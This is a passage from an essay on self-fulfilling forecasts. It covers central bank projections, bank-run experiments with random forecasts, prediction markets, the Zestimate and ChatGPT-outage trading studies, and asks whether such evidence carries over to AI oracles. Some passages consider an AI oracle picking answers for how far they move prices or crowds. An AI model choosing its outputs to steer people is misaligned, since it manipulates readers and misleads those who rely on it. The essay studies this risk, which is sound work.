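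A forecast that the euro would survive might have had some of the same effect, but only on investors who trusted the forecaster's judgement. The ECB's backing also affected investors who did not. Suppose an investor is convinced that Italy is ruined and holds a bond that has fallen to €90. She ignores a respected economist who forecasts a price of €98, and sells. But if a buyer with unlimited funds is ready to pay €98, she has no reason to accept €90, whatever she thinks of Italy. Other investors can work this out, so they bid the price up without waiting for the buyer to appear. (The ECB never named a price, so this example is a simplification.)

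The ECB could play that role because it creates euros, so it can't run out of them, and because it set no limit in advance on its purchases. An ordinary trader who bet on Italy's recovery could have lost her funding before she was proved right, like the arbitrageurs Shleifer and Vishny describe. If the ECB had announced a fixed sum, investors might have kept selling to see whether the money would be enough.

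This also explains how a programme can work without anyone using it. When sellers believe the buyer will turn up, they stop selling, and the buyer doesn't have to buy anything. An oracle's forecast can also remove the conditions that prompted it, but only while people believe it. The oracle has no money to back the forecast if someone decides to test it.

The pledge is hard to classify as either information or influence. Draghi revealed something true about what the ECB would do, though nothing new about Italian or Spanish finances. Unlike a company's new contract, the fact he revealed was one his own institution could choose to create, so the pledge counts as influence for judging how far a speaker can move events.

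The effect on the wider economy is less certain than the effect on yields. Altavilla and colleagues put the fall in yields into a model of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and estimated that it would lead to significant increases in economic activity, credit and prices in Italy and Spain. They did not measure whether those increases happened. The episode also can't separate the effect of Draghi's words from the effect of the institution behind them, because nobody without a central bank's backing made the same statement for comparison.

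### Laboratory tests of projections chosen to steer

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of a central bank's statements from the effect of the actions that back them, because the experimenter controls both. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants predict inflation in a simulated economy. A computer then calculates actual inflation partly from their predictions, since higher expected inflation leads to higher prices.

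In *The Stabilizing Effects of Publishing Strategic Central Bank Projections* (2023), Ahrens, Lustenhouwer and Tettamanzi added a central bank to such an economy. Before making their own forecasts each round, participants saw the economy's history and the bank's projection of inflation one period ahead. The projections were strategic, meaning that the bank chose them for their effect on expectations. Publishing them made the economy more stable.

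So a forecaster can steer people by its choice of number and leave them better off. But in the straight-line model, it can do this only by publishing a number that turns out to be wrong. Suppose inflation is 1%, the bank wants 2%, and its interest rate is already at zero, so it can't cut further. If it publishes a projection of x, inflation will be 0.5 + 0.5x. The honest projection is 1%, which leaves inflation at 1%. A projection of 2% produces inflation of only 1.5%. To get 2%, the bank has to project 3%, and everyone can see afterwards that it was wrong by a full point.

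If people respond to the miss by giving the next projection half as much weight, inflation becomes 0.75 + 0.25x, and the bank has to project 5% to reach the same 2%. Each time the bank reaches its target this way, it has to overstate the next projection by more. A central bank that could still cut its rate could avoid this by projecting 2% and then cutting the rate to make the projection accurate, but an oracle can never act to make its forecasts accurate.

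*Optimal forward guidance in monetary policy*, a theoretical paper, reaches the same conclusion more generally. The projections that produce the best economic results require the bank to mislead the public. If the bank restricts itself to projections that don't mislead, it will later be tempted to depart from them, as it would with a promise. Honest projections that the bank won't want to depart from help only if the public's own forecasts are noisier than the bank's or don't match the policy the bank carries out. The public therefore has most reason to follow a forecaster when the public is easiest to mislead, and the paper concludes that people can't trust central bank projections blindly.

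The same paper finds that the Fed's published projections of inflation and growth have differed systematically from those of professional forecasters. An attempt to steer expectations could produce this difference, but it could also arise without one, because Fed officials base their projections on the policy each of them considers best, while outside forecasters try to predict the policy the committee will actually adopt.

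Another laboratory study, *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, directly examined credibility. When the bank published a single number for future inflation, participants disagreed less, were more confident in their own forecasts and forecast more rationally. When it also published the range of outcomes it considered likely, much of this benefit disappeared, and participants made larger errors and trusted the projections less.

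The researchers then had people forecast alone, so that nobody else's forecast could affect the outcome, and the credibility of the bank's projections was significantly lower. In the group version, a participant who thinks the bank's projection is poor may still do best to use it, because inflation depends on what the others forecast and they can see the same projection. A projection can therefore guide people who don't believe it, if each expects the others to follow it.

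## When a forecast makes itself true

A price move makes a price forecast come true only if the move lasts until the forecast date. It makes a forecast of profits, defaults or votes come true only if it also changes what people do. Economists have worked out in theory when forecasts can fulfil themselves, and have tested several of the conditions in laboratory experiments. There is less evidence from real companies and elections.

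### Why a correct public forecast usually exists

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Simon argued that a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast, P, of the share of voters who will support a proposal, and the share who then support it is R(P). If the forecast is 0%, the result must be equal or higher. If the forecast is 100%, the result must be equal or lower. So if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, at least one forecast from 0% to 100% must equal its own result. This forecast is called a fixed point, and it will be correct if the pollster publishes it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several numbers at once, such as the vote shares of five parties.

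A fixed point can exist without the pollster being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose the pollster expects support to be 70% minus 0.4 times the forecast, because confident supporters stay at home, and so publishes the fixed point of 50%. If voters react only half as strongly, support will be 60%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

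*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows how a forecaster can manage without continuity or knowledge of R. The forecaster publishes many forecasts and records the errors. For each new question, an algorithm adds up the past errors for every possible forecast, giving more weight to errors from similar questions where the published number was close to the one being considered. It then picks the number at which past overestimates and underestimates balance. To answer later questions, it draws at random from the forecasting rules it has used so far.

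The guaranteed limit on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts. The simplest test is whether forecasts match outcomes on average. For that test, the paper's formula gives a gap of at most about 8 percentage points after 10,000 forecasts and 0.8 points after a million, with 95% confidence. These are worst-case figures, and a real forecaster would probably do better. But the guarantee holds for later forecasts only if people go on responding as they did before, and it is of little use for a one-off financial crisis.

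Such forecasts can also be right on average and still be nearly worthless. In the paper's example, the probability of an event is one point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is correct, because the probability jumps from above the forecast to below it at 50%. A forecaster that switches at random between 50% and a number just above it will be right on average, since the event happens about half the time. Its squared error is about 0.25, the worst available. If it had always forecast 0%, the event would have had a 1% chance and the error would have been 0.01.

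The paper concludes that a good forecaster should use its power to shape events. Whether it should depends on who chooses the direction in which it pushes them. If the event is a company's default, a forecast of 0% leads to 1% of companies defaulting and a forecast of 100% leads to 99% defaulting, yet both forecasts have the same squared error.

### Two correct forecasts for one bank

Whether there is one correct forecast or several depends largely on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a road are hermits, and depositors at a shaky bank are trackers.

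An experimental bank in *Do Sunspots Matter?* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2014) shows what trackers can do. Ten depositors have $100 each in the bank. Anyone who withdraws now gets $154, or an equal share of the bank's $1,000 if it can't pay everyone who withdraws in full. Whatever remains doubles, and the depositors who waited divide it. The table shows one depositor's choice.

| Other depositors who withdraw | She receives if she withdraws | She receives if she waits |
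|---|---|---|
| 0 | $154 | $200 |
| 2 | $154 | $173 |
| 3 | $154 | $154 |
| 5 | $154 | $92 |
| 7 | $125 | $0 |
| 9 | $100 | $0 |

She should wait if she expects fewer than three others to withdraw, and withdraw if she expects more than three. If an oracle announces that few people will withdraw and the depositors believe it, they all wait and receive $200 each. If it announces that most people will withdraw and they believe it, they all withdraw and receive $100 each. Both forecasts are correct, and the bank's investments are equally sound in both cases, but the second forecast costs the depositors $1,000 in total.

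If depositors believe a forecast that fewer than 30% of them will withdraw, none do, and if they believe a forecast above 30%, all of them do. A researcher who compared forecasts of 10% and 20% would measure a response slope of zero and could conclude that forecasts don't matter to this bank, although a forecast of 40% would destroy it. Rating triggers also produce a sudden jump at a threshold. So the low slopes estimated from analysts' price targets are reassuring only where people don't have a strong reason to copy one another.

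Trackers also change what a forecaster needs to be right. Palacio-Vera finds that when a group contains many hermits, a forecaster can be right in public if it could have been right in private, even without knowing how many people believe it. When everyone is a tracker, there may be no correct private forecast, because the outcome depends on what people expect. A public forecast can still be correct if everyone believes it. The forecaster then needs credibility but no insight into the bank. The European Central Bank's 2012 pledge did something similar for Italian and Spanish bonds, though the ECB could back it with unlimited money.

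### How private information can remove the second outcome

The depositors in the example all know exactly what the bank can pay. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed that if each person instead has slightly different private information, only one outcome may be possible.

A simpler example is a bank with many depositors. Those who withdraw receive $100, while those who wait receive $150 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails. The bank survives if the share of depositors who withdraw is smaller than its strength, s. A bank with a strength below 0 fails even if everyone waits, and one with a strength above 1 survives even if everyone withdraws. If all the depositors knew that s was 0.8, they could settle on either all withdrawing or all waiting.

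Suppose instead that each depositor has her own, slightly wrong estimate of s. Those with estimates well below 0 withdraw regardless of what they expect others to do. A depositor with an estimate just above that level knows that many others probably have lower estimates and will withdraw, so she withdraws too. That gives depositors with slightly higher estimates a reason to withdraw, and so on upwards. The same reasoning applies downwards from depositors with estimates well above 1, who will certainly wait.

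The two chains meet at a single cutoff. A depositor whose estimate is at the cutoff can't tell whether most other estimates are above or below hers, so to her every share of withdrawals from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that the share is below s is therefore s. Waiting is worth $150 × s on average and withdrawing is worth $100, so the cutoff is two-thirds. A bank with a strength of 0.8 survives and one with a strength of 0.5 fails. Since only one outcome is now possible at each of these strengths, a forecast can no longer determine which of two outcomes occurs.

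However, this works only if people's private estimates are precise enough compared with the information they all share. If a trusted oracle publishes its own precise estimate of the bank's strength, depositors will rely less on their private ones, and each will know that the others have seen the same number. Both outcomes can then become possible again. An oracle much better informed than its readers could therefore create the conditions in which its forecasts determine the outcome. Arifovic and Jiang describe a related model by Morris and Shin in which public information both tells people about the economy and helps them coordinate. Because of the second role, publishing more of it doesn't always leave people better off.

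### Random forecasts in the laboratory

Economists call a public signal a "sunspot" if it has no bearing on the economy but people may still coordinate on it. A random forecast is a sunspot because it contains no facts, so any response to it is due entirely to the forecast's influence.

*Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Fisher, 2005) gave the first direct evidence that such signals can move a market. Five buyers and five sellers traded in a market with two possible prices, and some traders did better at one price and some at the other. The experimenters publicly announced a forecast of the price. In a call market, where traders submit bids and offers without seeing anyone else's and a single price then clears them, trading always came to follow the announcements. In a double auction, where traders see bids and offers as they arrive, this happened only occasionally, because traders could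 watch what others were doing and had less need for a forecast of it.

The wording also mattered. According to Arifovic and Jiang's summary of the finding, people coordinate on an announcement only if its meaning is clear, everyone sees it, and a training period has led them to connect it with market results. An oracle with a long record that publishes a percentage to the whole world would meet all three conditions.

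Arifovic and Jiang then tested how random forecasts affect bank runs. Groups of ten people played the depositor game for 50 paid rounds. Each round began with a forecast, shown to everyone, that many or few would withdraw. The instructions said that a computer generated these forecasts at random and the experimenter knew no more than the participants. But in six practice rounds, the researchers had fixed the number of withdrawals so that every forecast came true.

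They varied the share of depositors who had to wait for waiting to pay more than withdrawing. Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2011), in *Experimental Evidence of Bank Runs as Pure Coordination Failures*, had tested the game without forecasts and found that groups reliably waited when this share was low and withdrew when it was high. In between, the result was hard to predict. Each version of the new experiment had six groups.

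| Share who must wait | Average withdrawals after a low forecast | Average withdrawals after a high forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 70% (four of the six groups) | 0.36 to 2.14 | 7.79 to 8.54 |
| 90% | 8.09 | 8.78 |

At 20% and 90%, the participants already had a good idea of what others would do and largely ignored the forecasts. At 70%, four groups switched between calm and panic whenever the random forecast changed. The other two groups followed the forecast for about the first 20 rounds and then ended in a permanent run.

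Across all six groups at 70%, a high forecast raised withdrawals by 5.09 people out of ten. If participants read the two forecasts as meaning that everyone or nobody would withdraw, the response slope was about 0.5. The same conversion gives 0.07 at 90% and less than 0.01 at 20%. Analysts' price targets, which mostly included real information, had slopes of about 0.02 to 0.39. These results are strong evidence that a forecast with no content can decide an outcome, at least when people are unsure what others will do. In *Are Sunspots Learnable?* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2019), groups in a simulated production economy also coordinated on irrelevant announcements, although some settled at a high or low level of output instead.

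### Larger groups

Real banks have more than ten depositors, and a later experiment suggests that group size matters a great deal. In *Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia and recruited 1,246 people. Some played in groups of ten and others in groups of 78 to 90. The researchers counted a group as settled if at least 80% of its members played the same way over the last ten rounds.

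| Version of the game | Groups of 10 | Groups of 78 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% must wait, forecast redrawn each round | 3 ran, 1 stayed calm, 2 followed the forecast | 4 ran |
| 70% must wait, forecast usually stays the same | 2 ran, 4 stayed calm | 4 ran |
| 50% must wait, forecast usually stays the same | 6 stayed calm | 4 stayed calm |

No large group settled on following the forecasts. One followed them for most of the game, but when the forecast turned optimistic in round 39, too few members went back to waiting, and the group ended in a run. Large and small groups began with similar withdrawal rates, so the difference developed as people watched one another. Questionnaire answers suggest that members of large groups were less certain what the others would do, and withdrawing was the safer choice.

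The small number of groups is another reason for caution. The experiment in the second row used almost the same settings as the 2014 experiment, in which four of six groups followed the forecasts throughout. This time none of the six did, though two followed them for a while. Across both experiments, four of twelve groups followed the forecasts throughout, half the rate in the 2014 experiment alone.

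The results from large groups are somewhat reassuring about an oracle that wants to steer a crowd back and forth, but less so about one that might start a run. When a bank is fragile, withdrawing is the safe choice for each depositor but harms depositors as a group. An optimistic forecast has to overcome that incentive to withdraw, while a pessimistic one doesn't. The participants also knew that the forecasts were random. Nobody has run the experiment on large groups with a forecaster who had a real record of success, which is the case most relevant to oracles.

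The experiment also bears on Morris and Shin's theory. Arifovic and colleagues calculated that, with a little uncertainty about payoffs, a closely related theory predicts a run in all three versions of the game, but every group in the safest version stayed calm. The participants knew the payoffs exactly, so this result doesn't refute the theory, but it is a reason not to rely on the theory to predict which of two outcomes people will choose.

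Differences between small and large groups can make an oracle's test results misleading. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, analyse a company that tries out a route-planning app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. They show that in the worst case, the test group makes the forecasts come true and the wider population makes them fail. The forecasts would then be accurate in the test only because they influenced the people in it.

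### Markets that reinforce expectations and markets that offset them

Cars Hommes, one of the researchers behind the large-group experiment, had earlier compared trackers and hermits in a market with no outside forecaster. In experiments he and three co-authors published in 2009, groups of six people forecast a price for 50 rounds, and a computer calculated the actual price from their average forecast. In some markets, each extra unit in the average forecast raised the price by about 0.95, as when speculators buy what they expect to go up. In others, it lowered the price by about 0.95, as when farmers who expect a high price plant more and create a glut. The fixed point was 60 in both kinds of market.

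In the offsetting markets, the price soon settled close to 60. In the reinforcing markets, the participants quickly agreed on a price, but that price moved above and below 60 in long, slow swings.

Suppose everyone forecasts 70. In the offsetting market, the price comes out at about 50.5, so the forecasters have missed by almost 20 and will reconsider. In the reinforcing market, the price is about 69.5, and hardly anyone would change a method that missed by only half a unit. The miss in the reinforcing market is only (1 − b) times the forecast's distance from the fixed point, so when the slope b is close to 1, almost any error is hard to notice.

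An oracle in a strongly reinforcing market could therefore be far from the fixed point and still have an excellent forecasting record, so its developers and readers would see little reason to correct it. But the experiment left out most of what anchors real prices, such as traders who study a company's accounts and bet against the crowd.

### From forecasts to real decisions

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence that forecasts affect real decisions comes from companies' responses to analysts' profit forecasts. The economist Stephen Terry found that spending on research and development grew more slowly at companies that had just met these forecasts than at companies that had just missed them.

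An invented example shows what was probably happening. Analysts expect a company to earn $100 million, but near the end of the year it is heading for $98 million. Investors tend to punish companies that miss forecasts, so the managers postpone $2 million of research. If we ignore tax, this raises earnings to $100 million and makes the forecast come true. The harm will appear years later, in products that the company develops late or not at all.

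The sudden difference in research spending at exactly the number the analysts had published is good evidence that managers aim for the forecast. Research counts as an expense, so a company that happens to spend less on it will also report a higher profit and be more likely to meet its forecast. But that alone would make research spending change gradually as profits rise, with no sudden difference at the forecast.

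Within a narrow range, the response slope for such a company is 1. If the analysts had forecast $99 million, it would have cut only $1 million of research. A company heading for $60 million could not reach the forecast with any acceptable cut, and its managers might not try. As with the bank, an average over all companies would obscure a strong response near one particular number. Managers also influence the forecasts by guiding analysts towards numbers they can beat, so a forecast that comes true is not always evidence that the analysts influenced the company's results.

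Moody's 2010 municipal upgrades also changed real spending, but it isn't clear that they changed the defaults that the ratings forecast. In Terry's case, however, the companies changed the profits that analysts had forecast.

Evidence on real bank runs is harder to interpret. On June 26, 2008, Senator Charles Schumer released a letter that questioned whether the bank IndyMac was viable. Depositors panicked, which some people blamed on the letter, and IndyMac failed about two weeks later. But it also had heavy losses on mortgages, so the letter may have only hastened the failure. Arifovic and Jiang cite a study of American banks in the Great Depression, in which Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason found that banks' own condition and shocks to the economy explained the risk of failure well in three of the crises, from late 1930 to late 1931. In early 1933, the risk rose by much more than those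 factors could explain. Self-fulfilling panic might account for that rise, but so might something the researchers couldn't measure.

### When prediction markets gain political influence

Forecasts can also affect decisions in elections. *Price as Focal Point*, dated April 2026, examines when prediction market prices are likely to change political behaviour. It predicts little direct effect on most voters. Donors, party officials and journalists respond more, because they have to decide early whom to fund, endorse or cover. A donor who sees a candidate's odds collapse may hold back money, which then weakens the campaign.

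The paper argues that the size of a price move matters less than whether it lasts, whether many traders are behind it and whether they agree. It combines the three in a score:

score = persistence × agreement × breadth

Persistence compares how much prices vary over 30 minutes with how much they vary over 5 minutes. It is above 1 if price moves build on one another and below 1 if they reverse. Agreement is near 1 when nearly all the trading is in one direction. Breadth is near 1 when no small group of traders holds most of the money. The table shows the score for the price of a contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election, traded on the market Polymarket.

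| Event | Immediate move | Move after four hours | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between Biden and Trump | +11.1 points | +2.0 points | 0.15 |
| Attempted assassination of Trump | +10.9 points | +10.9 points | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 points | −2.0 points | 0.22 |

The two largest moves were almost the same size, but one mostly reversed within four hours. The paper predicts that the move that lasted had much more effect on donors and party officials.

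That prediction is plausible but untested. The paper had no figures for how concentrated the traders' positions were, so it assumed a moderate level for all three events, and it based its ratings of agreement on descriptions of the trading. It doesn't measure what donors or officials did afterwards. The most consequential event also fits the prediction poorly. The debate has the lowest score, yet the odds that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to about 50% within a day or so of it, and he did withdraw. That score is for a different contract, and party leaders, who had also watched the debate, may have reacted to it rather than to the odds. Even so, a low score evidently doesn't mean that nothing will happen. The paper calls the size of the effect an open question.

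Its observation about timing is more useful. Polymarket seems to have had most influence between June and August 2024, when people were asking whether Biden would stay in the race. Trading was still thin, so a modest bet could move the price a long way. By October, the same bet would have moved it less than a tenth as far, and many of the decisions the price might have affected were over. Influencing the race through the market would therefore have been cheapest when it mattered most. The random bets on Manifold suggest that in a small market the effect of such a bet could last for weeks.

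The most accurate source doesn't reliably get the most attention either. By one measure the paper cites, the small market PredictIt got 93% of its 2024 contracts right, compared with 78% at its larger rival Kalshi and 67% at Polymarket, the most widely quoted of the three, though the platforms also differed in other ways. Rival prices weaken one another's influence, because people can't coordinate on a number if they are looking at different ones. That protection would disappear if most people consulted the same oracle.

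A forecast that strongly favours one side can also reduce that side's chance of winning. On the day of the Brexit referendum in 2016, betting markets gave Remain a chance of about 75%, and in October of that year forecasters gave Hillary Clinton 84% to 90%, but both lost. Their supporters may have grown complacent, much as investors' withdrawals can improve returns in Levmore's private equity example. But outcomes with a 10% to 25% chance happen fairly often without any such reaction, so two cases aren't enough to show whether complacency played a part.

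### The conditions side by side

A forecast can make itself true without meeting every condition in the table below. For a forecast of Friday's share price to do so, people have to believe it and other traders have to be slow to correct the price, but the company doesn't have to change. A forecast of a bank run works because depositors copy one another, and there may be nothing for arbitrage to correct.

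| Condition | Evidence that it helps a forecast come true | The opposite condition and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual reinforcement: people gain by doing what they expect others to do | Random forecasts shifted about five depositors in ten when the right choice was unclear (Arifovic and Jiang) | People gain by doing the reverse. Prices in Hommes's offsetting markets soon settled near the fixed point |
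| Common knowledge: everyone sees the forecast and knows that others do | Announcements always came to guide trading when traders couldn't see one another's bids (Duffy and Fisher) | People have other signals. The announcements rarely worked when bids were visible |
| Credibility: readers trust the source, or expect others to | United's shares fell 76% when traders took an old bankruptcy story for news | Readers discount the source. Share prices responded to analysts' bias only about 15% as strongly as to their information |
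| Weak arbitrage: nobody can cheaply push the price back | Traders on Manifold had undone only 44% of random price changes after 60 days | Informed traders act at once. The effect of random racetrack bets vanished within about 20 minutes |
| Real feedback: the forecast changes the thing it describes | Companies cut research to reach the profits that analysts had forecast (Terry) | The forecast changes only a price. The false story about United didn't make the airline bankrupt |
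| Horizon: the forecast date comes before the effect fades | United's shares stayed below their estimated normal price for about a week, long enough for a forecast for that Friday | The date comes later. The effect of analysts' bias reversed after about three months, well before a 12-month target falls due |

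## Whether evidence from human forecasters carries over to AI

Almost all measurements so far concern analysts, rating agencies, central banks and other human forecasters. An AI oracle might choose its answers more skilfully and reach far more people at once. Its readers might not see one another's answers, and might trust it more or less than they trust a person. Some of these differences would raise the estimates and others would lower them. Researchers have measured some of them on AI systems, but we can only extrapolate the rest.

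### A machine estimate with a measured slope

The Zestimate is the closest thing to an oracle with a known response slope. It is an estimate of a home's market value, which the property website Zillow publishes for about 104 million American homes. Market value is the price a home would fetch, so the Zestimate is in effect a price forecast that both buyer and seller can read.

*Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) measured the Zestimate's effect on home prices in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. It used three revisions that Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019, each of which abruptly changed the estimates for most homes while the homes stayed the same. Comparing homes with high and low Zestimates wouldn't have isolated the effect, because an attractive home has a high estimate and a high price for the same reason. When a revision raised a home's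 Zestimate by 1%, the seller asked 0.733% more. Once the home was on the market, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.081%, for a given asking price.

Suppose a home's Zestimate and asking price would both have been $500,000, but a revision adds $10,000 to the Zestimate. The seller asks about $7,300 more. If buyers ignore the higher asking price, the home sells for about $800 more. If they accept it in full, the home sells for about $8,100 more. The slope for the sale price is therefore between 0.08 and 0.8, a range that includes the 0.16 estimated for analysts' price targets and the 0.6 that Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed for profits.

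Some of this response may be an information effect, since Zillow revises its algorithm to make it more accurate. The slope may also reflect the housing market as much as the use of an algorithm to make the forecast. Homes sell rarely, no two are quite alike, and a trader who thinks one is overpriced can't bet against it.

Zillow also feeds asking and sale prices back into the algorithm, so a mistaken estimate could be partly self-confirming. In simulations by Fu and colleagues, such errors soon died out, because each step passed on only part of the error and the algorithm averages over several comparable homes. The pandemic provided a real-world test. In March 2020 prices rose above trend in some postal districts and fell below it in others, and the gap between the two groups closed within a few months.

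According to NYU Stern's *Zillow’s Zestimate*, home value estimates that are too high can make homes take longer to sell, while estimates that are too low may reduce the sale price. If so, low estimates are more easily self-fulfilling, because a seller can choose to accept too little but can't make a buyer pay too much.

### The average answer and the most influential one

An event study measures the average price effect of analysts' recommendations, which analysts mostly didn't choose for that effect. An oracle with the goal of moving a price could search for the answer that would move it most. The average effect of human recommendations would then understate the oracle's influence.

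*Performative Power* (2022) gives this maximum a name and a definition. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in behaviour that it could cause by any action open to it:

P = max over f of the average over users u of |z_f(u) − z(u)|

Here z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the firm took action f. *Performative Prediction* explains that because P is a maximum, the measured effect of any single action is a lower bound on P.

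Search advertising shows how loose that bound can be. An advertisement in the second slot on a results page drew a click 2.33% of the time, and moving it to the first slot added 0.48 percentage points, or 21%. The search company's performative power is therefore at least 0.48 points. But the company could also leave the advertisement out, which would lower the click rate by 2.33 points, nearly five times as much.

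How far an oracle could exceed the average effect depends on how much the effects of its possible answers differ and how well it can predict them. Suppose it has 1,000 candidate answers that would raise a share price by 1.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 1%. The best of them would raise it by about 4.8%. If the oracle's predictions had a correlation of only 0.5 with the real effects, the answer it picked would raise the price by about 3.2%. If the standard deviation were 0.1%, even the best answer would raise the price by only about 1.9%. Loh and Stulz found that a minority of recommendations were influential, which suggests that the effects do differ, but nobody has measured the spread for AI answers. An oracle that outputs a bare number also has far fewer answers to choose from than one that writes paragraphs, and readers may not believe an extreme number.

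The lower bound for advertising assumes that one user's clicks don't affect another's. This assumption often fails for forecasts. If an experimenter showed a gloomy forecast to 1% of a bank's depositors, a few might withdraw their money without endangering the bank, but showing it to all of them could start a run. A trial on a small share of users can therefore greatly understate the effect of a full release.

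Systems that learn from their users can amplify a small change as well. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment on a video platform that serves the average user about 400 videos a day. A campaign altered at most one recommendation in 400, yet total usage rose by about 2% that week and night-time usage by nearly 15%, and some of the effect lasted for several weeks. This probably happened because the recommender adapted to the new behaviour and changed what it showed next. An oracle that keeps training on its readers' reactions might also amplify small changes, though watching videos is very different from trading shares.

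### One adviser for millions of people

Analysts compete, so each one has only part of the market's attention. Suppose investors average the forecasts of ten analysts, and a share price rises by 60 cents for each dollar that the average rises. A researcher who studied one analyst at a time would find that the price rises by 6 cents for each dollar that the analyst's forecast rises, a slope of 0.06. If all the investors switched to the same oracle, its slope would be 0.6. Real investors don't weigh analysts equally, and analysts often repeat one another, so multiplying a measured slope by the number of analysts gives only an upper bound on the oracle's slope.

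Relying on one adviser also changes what happens to mistakes. If n traders each make an error with standard deviation s, and the correlation between any two errors is r, then the variance of their average error is

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Suppose s, the typical size of each trader's error, is 10%. With 100 traders whose errors are independent, the average forecast is off by about 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is off by about 5.5%, and it would still be off by about 5.5% with a million traders, because averaging doesn't cancel the part of the error they share.

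*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross and So, 2026) simulated a market in which language models did the trading. The more capable models behaved more alike. Adding more of them made the market less risky when their shared reasoning was accurate, but their similarity increased the risk when they all read the same misinformation. If this holds outside the simulation, competition between AI developers will protect markets less than the number of developers suggests. However, the models in the simulation made the trades themselves, whereas people who consult a model can ignore it.

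### When ChatGPT stopped working

Outages of ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, let economists see what real investors do without it. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) studied 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours and lasted about 100 minutes on average.

The study compares each share during ChatGPT outages with the same share at the same time of day on earlier days. On March 20, 2023, for example, ChatGPT went down at 12:41 p.m. and was still down when the market closed. The study compares each five-minute interval of that afternoon with the same interval on the preceding five trading days, excluding March 15, when ChatGPT also failed. This controls for lasting differences between companies and the usual patterns within a trading day. OpenAI gave causes for 11 of the outages, such as software bugs and power failures, none related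 to the stock market. The sample covers 2,340 shares popular with retail investors, individuals who trade for themselves.

| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Amount by which a trade moves the price | −15% |
| Volatility within five-minute intervals | −9.0% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility common to an industry | −20.6% |
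| Volatility common to the whole market | −27.5% |

The study also found signs that investors trade more alike when ChatGPT is available. Within an industry, the strongest common pattern in returns accounted for 20.8% of their variation at normal times and 14.1% during outages. Three measures that infer disagreement from unusual trading volume rose during outages, and the balance between retail buying and selling became less steady. If ChatGPT normally leads investors to trade in the same direction, that balance should also have become less one-sided during outages, but it didn't do so significantly.

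The study used later returns to judge whether the similar trading was well informed. At normal times, prices kept falling for a few minutes after heavy retail selling and then recovered within three to five days, which suggests that the sellers had overreacted. The recovery was weaker during outages, although that difference is only marginally significant. Buyers, by contrast, seem to have benefited from ChatGPT. In results presented in June 2026, shares that retail investors bought during outages did worse over the next three days than shares they bought at normal times.

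The fall in retail trading is the most convincing result. It remained when days with company news or inflation reports were excluded, and it disappeared when each outage was dated a day too early. But some investors may only have postponed their trades. The market-wide results are weaker. Market-wide volatility is the same for every share at any moment, so these results rest on 21 episodes regardless of the number of shares in the sample. If the market happened to be calm during those episodes, volatility would be low and shares would have less movement in common, so chance could produce both results. A 5.6% fall in retail volume also seems too small to reduce market-wide volatility by a quarter, unless professionals were relying on ChatGPT too.

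There is evidence that investors were using generative AI to trade. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* that total trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies owned by institutions that trade often. Lee reports in *Accounting for AI in the stock market* that volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight outages between February and August 2023.

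The two outage studies report much the same effects but interpret them differently. In both, individual trades moved prices less and volatility fell while ChatGPT was down. Cheng and colleagues infer that fewer traders were acting on real information, since a well-informed trade moves the price more. They also find that AI-assisted trading makes prices reflect companies' fundamentals better in the long run. Xiaoxue He infers that retail investors went back to buying after falls and selling after rises, which makes it easier for others to trade. Cheng and colleagues' interpretation implies that ChatGPT has an information effect, while He's implies that it has mostly an influence effect.

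Both could be right about different years. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which AI tools make trades better informed but also make traders' errors more alike, so as the tools spread, markets become more efficient at first and then less efficient. It finds that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages, and that the gains peaked around October 2023, about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch. All the outages in the earlier study came before that peak.

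Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT supports the more favourable reading. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that during the ban Italian analysts made fewer and less accurate forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The gap between buying and selling prices widened during the ban but narrowed during the American outages. The ban lasted weeks, so analysts and investors had more time to feel the loss than in an outage of an hour or two.

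None of this evidence gives a response slope. The outage studies had no data on users' prompts, ChatGPT's answers or individual trading accounts, so they can't show what number ChatGPT gave or how far anyone followed it. The paper behind HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact* used the answers to more than 1.7 million questions about shares on a large Chinese AI platform. The more favourable the answers about a company were, the higher its abnormal return was that day, especially when users reacted well to them. But good news about a company would both make the answers more favourable and raise the return, and the researchers say they haven't shown that AI moves prices.

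### Private answers

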